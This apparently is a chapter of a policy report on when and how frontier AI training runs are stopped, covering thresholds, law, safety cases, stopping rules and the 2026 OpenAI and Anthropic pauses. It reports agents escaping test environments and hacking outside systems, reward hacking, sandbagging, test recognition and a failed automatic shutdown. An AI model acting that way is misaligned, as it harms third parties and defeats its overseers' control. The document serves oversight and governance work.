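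A lower threshold has a drawback too, since it covers more models that are not dangerous. The investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Legislators can reduce that problem by adding a revenue test, as California did, but this would exempt a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

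OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using loss instead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal, in which each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. These limits would bind pretraining directly, unlike a rule about release. They would also account for better pretraining methods, because a more efficient method lowers the loss and brings the model to the limit sooner.

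Pretraining loss cannot measure what a model gains after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary, Kaplan responded to Pachocki that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to push reinforcement learning harder, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

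Training compute and loss are more useful for deciding when to test a model than whether to stop training it. A developer could agree to run capability tests at fixed amounts of compute and whenever loss falls below a set figure, then use the results to decide whether to continue the run.

### What the law requires before release

According to GovAI, the EU's AI Act and the AI laws of California and New York are among the rules that drew on the company frameworks. All three mainly set out what a developer must do by the time it releases a model, and none requires a licence to begin training.

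Under the EU Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

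The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must have a safety framework in place at least two weeks before they put a model on the market, and must send the Commission a report on it by release. They also promise to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This promise comes closer to a legal rule on training than anything in the American laws, but each developer defines acceptable risk for itself.

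California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

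SB 53 does not require a company's framework to include a duty to stop training, but the state could penalise a company that included such a duty and then ignored it. The company could still remove the duty if it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53, so its remaining commitments to delay may not be enforceable in this way. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

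New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the final law does not include this prohibition.

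#### Models under test in Europe

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The question became urgent in 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption covered such tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

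The wording of the exemption favours the companies, since a model under test is not yet on the market. But the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting outside the laboratory. The companies could reply that this phrase in the Act refers to planned trials, not accidents.

The duty to notify the Commission, however, suggests that the Act can apply before a model is released, because the duty can arise as soon as a developer knows that a run will cross 10²⁵ operations, which may be before training starts. The Commission also has a stronger case if the developer later sells the model in Europe, since it can then argue that the duty to assess and reduce risks covers the model's whole development. If the developer never releases the model, as might happen if it decides to abandon it, the Commission would have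 to show that internal use alone brings the model under the Act.

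## Weighing the evidence and making the decision

Capability thresholds define which findings should stop a run, but test results are often too thin or too disputed to show whether a model has crossed one. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Without enough evidence, a project stops if its leaders have to show that it is safe but continues if reviewers have to show that it is dangerous.

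### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and cold rubber seals more slowly. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned about this the evening before. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from participants' testimony.

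NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. That afternoon Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, heard the forecast and called his engineers together. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had blown past the primary seals than on any other flight.

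At 5.45 pm Florida time, Thiokol raised the problem by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and did not tell Aldrich.

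A larger teleconference began at 8.45 pm. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. Someone pointed out that soot had also escaped on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had been much worse. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching if the O-rings were below 53°F.

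NASA's managers objected to Thiokol's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, later said that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the rule might have grounded the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

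Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, using a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they could not get the managers to listen. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

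At about 11 pm Thiokol told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, so it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke.

The data had been just as inconclusive at 9 pm, when Thiokol treated that as a reason to wait. The burden of proof then shifted. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, whereas a normal flight review required proof that it was safe. Lund agreed that the roles had switched and said he had not noticed until days later.

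The engineers could not have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, noted that even a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five held. Brian Russell, another Thiokol manager, told an interviewer 40 years later that the engineers had been saying the launch would significantly increase the risk, but that to prove it unsafe they would have had to show it was going to fail (The Public's Radio).

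Mulloy disputed this account. He testified that NASA had not told Thiokol to reconsider, and he cited tests in which O-rings had sealed at 30°F, though these were done in a test device rather than a real joint. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

NASA had a similar failure in 2003, when its managers decided that a foam strike on the shuttle Columbia was no threat, despite their engineers' concerns. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew. Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, saw "echoes" of Challenger, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

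OpenAI slowed work on Astra on the basis of a few days of test results and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous.

### Safety cases for frontier models

A developer that writes a safety case accepts the burden of proof. It states a main claim, for example that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack, and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine the argument if true.

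The main claim in a safety case at Thiokol would have been that the booster joints would seal at 26°F. The coldest test of the joint's complete sealing system that Mulloy knew of was at 40°F. That gap would have ruled out a launch, however strongly anyone felt about the schedule.

A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Several proposals would extend them to AI training. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers should have to show that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments start by requiring notice of planned frontier runs and later require a safety case for each one. If regulators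 remained unconvinced, the run would not go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) advises developers to sketch the case while planning the run.

Most work on AI safety cases has dealt with whether to release a model. Feakins and colleagues object that developers test a finished model, find no serious problem and call it safe. Aircraft makers have to justify their design decisions from the start of development, and a successful test flight is only part of their argument. A safety case written at the end can easily become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

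#### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published an unusually detailed safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind made an inability argument, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were secretly pursuing its own goals. The company argued that a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as a top human expert to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

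Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument. In their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026), they question whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The firm's ordinary controls failed even though nobody had hidden anything, and a model with access to important systems could do similar damage by mistake.

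The tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and had not defined "severe harm". The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing enough to make the review possible.

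#### Many links, each slightly doubtful

Long arguments are also weaker because small doubts about each component compound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small part of a cyberattack safety case, in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 48%.

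This calculation assumes that the components are independent. Developers can do better by supporting each claim with several different arguments, so that a single error does not invalidate it. But a complete safety case has many more than seven components, and nobody can honestly be 99.3% sure of a judgement about what a new model might do.

#### Right conclusions on weak evidence

In 2026 METR twice agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about a model but criticised the argument for it. The first review assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work or otherwise act against its developer's wishes. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the results. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

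The second review covered the risk that the model could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) thought provided little evidence, in part because of its small sample. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other tests and the lack of public reports of such automation.

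Public experience with a released model is reasonable evidence about it, but reviewers deciding on a training run have no such evidence. The tests available to them are also becoming less informative. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A safety case can currently help reviewers find weaknesses in an argument, but it cannot support the very high confidence that a catastrophic risk would require.

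### Deciding in advance what will stop a run

Reviewers can avoid some arguments about ambiguous results by agreeing on a stopping rule before they see the results. Clinical trials have the best-developed rules. In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee examines the results during the trial and recommends whether to continue. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, researchers should state beforehand who sits on the committee, how independent it is, who will see the interim results and who makes the final decision to stop.

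Usually only a few people can see the results while a trial is running. In *A randomized clinical trial of unfractioned heparin for treatment of sepsis*, one statistician held the full data and gave the comparison between treatments only to a three-member board. Doctors who knew which treatment was ahead might have changed how they enrolled or treated patients. Monitoring committees often only advise. In the *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, for example, the trial's steering group makes the final decision.

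#### Why five looks give too many false alarms

Researchers conventionally call a difference between treatments significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. That standard works for a single look at the data, but a committee that looks repeatedly is more likely to see a significant difference by chance at least once.

Suppose 1,000 committees each monitor a trial of a drug that does nothing. Each committee checks the results five times, at equal intervals, and stops the trial if they are significant at the 5% level. About 50 trials stop at the first check. At the second, 50 would again be significant, but about 17 of these have already stopped, so 33 more stop. The third check adds about 24, the fourth 19 and the fifth 16. In total, about 142 committees, or 14%, find an effect that does not exist.

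If each look used only new patients, the rate would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The actual rate is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients, so successive results tend to be similar. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* show the same problem, with false-alarm rates above 8% for two looks and 11% for four.

In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed requiring much stronger evidence at early looks at the data. With five looks, the difference at look *k* must be at least 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

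| Look | Total false alarms if every cut-off is 5% | O'Brien-Fleming cut-off, in standard errors | The same cut-off as a significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

These cut-offs bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. They require few extra patients, because the final test is only slightly stricter than it would have been without the earlier looks. In the simulations, adding one interim look raised the maximum number of patients per group from 500 to no more than 519.

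#### What a developer can copy

A developer could adopt most of the procedure. Before a run begins, it could write down the checkpoints, the tests, the scores that would trigger a stop and the names of the people who decide. Evaluators could send the results straight to a small independent group, before anyone with a stake in the run can explain away a bad score. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for an agency that would approve training runs, includes one such rule, which would let the agency's board pause a run if new forecasts of the model's abilities were so high that the board would probably have refused permission at the start.

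The O'Brien-Fleming cut-offs, however, would be dangerous to copy. They keep researchers from stopping too early because of a lucky result. Reviewers who applied them to a hazardous ability would ignore all but the most extreme warnings at the first checkpoints, when stopping saves the most money and prevents the most harm.

Unlike a drug in a trial, a model also changes during training, so a clean result on day 110 of a run is weak evidence about the model on day 130. If a model recognises that it is being tested and holds back, it may do so on every question, so a thousand questions could be no more reassuring than ten.

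Repeated testing can stop safe models and let dangerous ones through. If a test wrongly raises the alarm for 10% of safe models, and its errors are independent from one test to the next, a safe run with four checkpoints has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who have seen a few false alarms may rerun the test until the model passes. If each attempt misses 20% of dangerous models, allowing up to three attempts would let 49% of them through. The stopping rule should limit the number of retests and say how reviewers will combine the results.

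### How much an all-clear is worth

Suppose pretraining has finished and reviewers must decide whether reinforcement learning may start. Before testing, they think there is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous ability. Their test flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones.

Out of 10,000 such models, 500 would be dangerous and 9,500 safe. The test would flag 400 of the dangerous models and miss 100. It would also wrongly flag 950 of the safe ones and clear the other 8,550. A model that the test clears therefore has a 100 in 8,650 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.2%. For a flagged model, the chance is 400 in 1,350, or about 30%, so it is still more likely to be safe.

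Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on what is at stake. Assume that continuing with a safe model brings some gain, and that continuing with a dangerous one causes a loss 200 times as large. If *p* is the chance of danger, continuing is worthwhile only if 1 − *p* is greater than 200 × *p*, so *p* must be below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Even after the all-clear, the chance of danger is above that limit, so the reviewers should refuse.

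The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of danger after an all-clear | Highest acceptable chance | Continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2% | 0.5% | No |
| Initial chance of danger is 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Initial chance of danger is 10% | 2.4% | 0.5% | No |
| Test catches 95% of dangerous models | 0.3% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Test clears 99% of safe models | 1.1% | 0.5% | No |
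| Loss is 50 times the gain | 1.2% | 2.0% | Yes |
| Loss is 1,000 times the gain | 1.2% | 0.1% | No |

The share of safe models that the test clears is the easiest input to measure, because developers have plenty of harmless models to try it on, but it is also the only input that hardly matters after an all-clear. The others are largely guesses. Forecasts from smaller runs can inform the initial 5% but cannot establish it, and the size of the loss depends on events that have never happened. Even the 80% is uncertain, because developers can train a model to hide an ability and see how often the test finds it, but a model that learned to hide the ability by itself might do so differently.

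With the other inputs unchanged, the decision flips if the initial chance is below 2.2%, if the test catches more than about 91% of dangerous models, or if the loss is less than about 85 times the gain. Reasonable people could easily disagree by more than these margins. A reviewer who starts at 1% and one who starts at 10% can accept the same test result and still vote differently. They can at least use the arithmetic to see that they disagree about the starting estimate, so they do not spend time arguing about the test.

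If a second test is as good as the first and makes independent errors, two all-clears lower the chance of danger to about 0.26%, and the run may continue. But if half of the 100 dangerous models that the first test missed had deliberately underperformed, and would fool the second test in the same way, the chance would be about 0.8%, which is still too high. A second test helps far more if it works differently from the first, for example by examining the model's internal activity instead of its answers.

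Reviewers could also ask for better safeguards. If isolating the model would prevent nine in ten losses, the effective loss would fall to 20 times the gain, and the highest acceptable chance would rise to 4.8%. The original all-clear would then be enough for the run to proceed, but an alarm would still stop it.

### Voting, and keeping a record

Reviewers will judge this evidence differently, so the committee's voting rule affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose that each of five reviewers would approve a dangerous run 20% of the time and object to a safe one 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent.

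| Votes needed to approve | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

If wrongly continuing is 200 times as bad as wrongly stopping, requiring four votes is better than requiring three whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.7%. Requiring unanimity is best only above about 20%. At the 1.2% in the example, four votes would be the right requirement.

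Real reviewers read the same documents and share some of the same blind spots, so these figures overstate how much extra votes protect. The team that examined DeepMind's safety case reduced this problem by having each member read the case and note concerns alone before any discussion. A committee could collect written estimates before it meets. The chair should also ask each member by name for a vote. At the end of the Challenger teleconference, Reinartz asked only a general question, and he could take the silence that followed for agreement.

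#### Written reasons

The Presidential Commission found several inches of paper from Challenger's readiness reviews, none of which mentioned the O-ring problem. NASA had formally restricted launches after a seal was damaged on an earlier flight, and Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The most senior officials did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

A useful record of the committee's decision would be short and specific. It should state the exact decision, the evidence the committee saw, the evidence it wanted but did not get, each member's estimate of the risk, and any rule the committee waived. It should also state what result would change the decision and when any approval expires, since a model in training soon differs from the one the committee assessed.

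Reviewers may also sign a document they do not understand, particularly if AI wrote much of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each decision-maker complete a "personal understanding statement". In it, decision-makers would give evidence that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this understanding for two scenarios but have not yet tried them on anyone.

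#### Recorded dissent

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after his company had approved the launch. NASA managers told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. the next day, they told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it.

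Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. A dissenting reviewer should therefore be able to write the objection in their own words and send it directly to whoever makes the final decision, rather than rely on the winning side to summarize it.

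A company can publish criticism of its own conclusions. Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review by two other employees and an outside review by METR. But a formal right to dissent is of little use if colleagues punish people for using it. Witnesses in NASA's investigation of its troubled 2024 Starliner flight described yelling in meetings and managers who ignored dissent (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*).

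#### Wrong stops and wrong goes

A developer that wrongly continues a dangerous run will probably find out, because something will go wrong. The harm from wrongly stopping a safe run is hard to trace, like the deaths caused by a delayed drug trial, so reviewers could become too cautious without noticing. If the review body keeps each reviewer's estimates, it can check them later, for instance when a rival releases a similar model.

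The loss from a wrong stop also depends heavily on how long the stop lasts. In the example, continuing after the first all-clear has an expected loss of about 1.3 times the gain from a safe run, and refusing outright brings neither gain nor loss. Suppose the reviewers instead pause the run for a second, independent test, and the delay loses 2% of the gain. If they continue only after another all-clear, the expected benefit is about 41% of the gain, after subtracting the loss from the delay. If they later learn that the two tests share a blind spot, they can still refuse and lose only the 2%.

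## Carrying out a stop, as AI companies did in 2026

A developer that decides to pause has many jobs running at once and must work out which of them the decision covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to do this in 2026, when they halted or delayed work several times, for periods ranging from two weeks to an open-ended suspension. Usually they stopped one stage of training or one group of models and continued their other work.

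In one of the earlier cases, OpenAI paused internal use, rather than training, of a new model built for long tasks after incidents in which the model worked around its restrictions. OpenAI then rebuilt the safeguards.

### OpenAI's summer halts

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. In early August, OpenAI found signs that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The break-in and the Astra findings led to separate but overlapping restrictions.

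Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped jobs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower, more secure way to execute code, then checked each kind of job separately before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It counted its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest work. During the pause, staff secured the training environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring. The pause began in July, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

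OpenAI began restricting Astra on 7 August. It paused work that did not meet its new security requirements. Whenever Astra was used as an agent, monitors read its written reasoning and could call in staff to interrupt it. Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment research.

The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI first wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. OpenAI described the large run as "planned" in August and as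 "restarted" in September, so it is unclear whether any of it took place before the hold. If not, the company was delaying a start, which wastes much less than interrupting a run.

OpenAI also wrote a rule for future stops. When the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Thiokol's engineers had wanted before the Challenger launch.

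#### What the August halts cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so a job that runs a model on 10,000 chips would need the equivalent of another 2,000 for monitoring. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

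Lost training time could easily cost more. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, for the run behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Leaving that many chips idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. The real loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company shifted resources towards safety.

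### How OpenAI settled the question about Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in its training data. The company built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended web browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

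The tests had confirmed the worry from August, so OpenAI's argument for going ahead depended entirely on its safeguards. OpenAI considered both the danger that people would use Astra for attacks and the danger that Astra would attack on its own initiative.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests with requests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals are still weak protection by themselves. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also added software that screens for misuse, treated accounts it considered risky more strictly, and limited who could use Astra's most advanced hacking skills.

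To test the second danger, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking nearby systems. Sol, running without the safeguards used in released products, tried to attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can automatically stop unauthorised activity.

OpenAI also concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Models under internal test had evidently been running with less protection than the models customers used, which supports putting a separate gate before internal use.

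OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it had first raised the alarm. It initially limited access to businesses, which could use the model to fix their own weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Semafor compared this with Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict the release of its Mythos model.

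Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and limits. The company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and how the cheating test related to the model's training and to the July break-in. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Readers needed that caution earlier, because a perfect score is less reassuring if the test resembles something the model was trained on.

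### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it, too, had paused some training. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the pause covered reinforcement learning on unreleased models and lasted several weeks. It followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

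Both companies had reason to stop reinforcement learning in particular. A model rewarded for completing tasks can learn to earn the reward in ways its trainers never intended, including harmful ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had kept believing it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet, and had been willing to do harm to finish its task. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in after its own incident, concluded that OpenAI's agents had been trying to get a high score rather than following a longer-term scheme. More training under the same rewards might have strengthened this behavior.

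Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions, blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers had moved to security work, but that began in April, so the pause did not cause it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic asked METR to review its incidents.

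### OpenAI's September halt

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside service. Later that month, OpenAI announced a new halt in training, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company linked the halt to the 20 September incident. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a story in The Verge, gives that day as the start of the halt.

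This halt was wider than the ones in August. It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Its stated scope did not include less capable models or use of the top models without tools. Including evaluations made sense because the July break-in had happened during a test, and a halt to training alone would have let such tests continue.

According to TechSpot, OpenAI was to resume its paused programme after validating its fixes and completing further tests in which people try to defeat the safeguards. It abandoned the model involved in the incident, losing the computing power already used to train it, and planned a new training run with better alignment. Condon reported that the company told the Associated Press it expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

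#### The stop button that did not work

The September incident also tested whether OpenAI could stop a single run. Its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

Detection had clearly improved since the summer, as OpenAI's target was an alert within 30 minutes. But the standing order gave staff only another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alarm was false or pause the activity. If the order applied to this alert, they were about two hours late. A shutdown mechanism and the people who must act when it fails both need regular tests. In the imaginary gate schedule earlier, reviewers asked, before pretraining began, for a rehearsed way to stop. They should ask for another rehearsal before reinforcement learning,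 when the model has tools and a slow response is more dangerous.

#### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier.

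Withholding a release prevents less than halting a training run, because staff can still use the model unless a separate rule restricts them. The company mainly gives up sales. Still, OpenAI's decision is good evidence that its release gate could stop a finished product while the company was reportedly preparing to go public.

Axios and Eadicicco reported that Anthropic also held back a stronger "Model 2" in August and had paused the general release of its new advanced models by 30 November.

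### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

Anthropic decided in November to move the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation Amodei gave when he announced the delay. Anthropic had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached, and it wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

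Delaying pretraining makes sense when the concern is theft, because there are no weights to steal until the run begins. A run that started in November would have produced valuable checkpoints while the company was still strengthening its defences.

*Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the delay covered pretraining, not all of Anthropic's research, and that current models stayed on sale. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) says the company would extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. They came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, whose work advances the frontier,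 so the company gave up skilled labour as well as time.

#### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next one

In the same essay, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. At the extreme, models would design their own successors without people taking part or understanding the process.

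In the imaginary schedule described earlier, the rule would apply at the internal-use gate. The model would finish training on day 150, and staff could use it for safety research immediately but not for capabilities research until day 164. They could continue capabilities research with the previous model in the meantime, so the rule would delay only the speedup from the new model.

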